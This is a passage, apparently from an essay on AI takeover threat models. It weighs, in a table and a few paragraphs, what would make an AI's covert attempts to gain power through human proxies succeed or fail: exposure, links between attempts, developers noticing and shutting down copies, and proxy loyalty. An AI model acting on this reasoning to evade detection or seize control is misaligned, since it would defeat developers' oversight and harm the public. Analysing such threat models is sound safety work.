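| Chance that a failure ends the programme | Nobody traces the advice, or nobody believes the evidence | One leaked conversation exposes every proxy |
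| Speed of learning | The AI learns more from each failure than governments do | Governments share what they find |
| Rivals | Few competitors have AI as good | Many do |
| Control over a winner | The proxy still needs the AI to govern | He can replace it or ignore it |

The chance of exposure and how closely the attempts are linked are probably the most important of these. An AI that could keep trying unnoticed for decades might succeed even if its success rate were well below 1%, but an AI with a 3% success rate would be unlikely to succeed if developers were likely to notice one of the first few failures and shut down every copy.

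Some of these quantities also depend on each other. Proxies who do not know they are working for an AI cannot expose it, but they have no reason to obey it after they win. Those who know might be more loyal, but any of them could go to the police.
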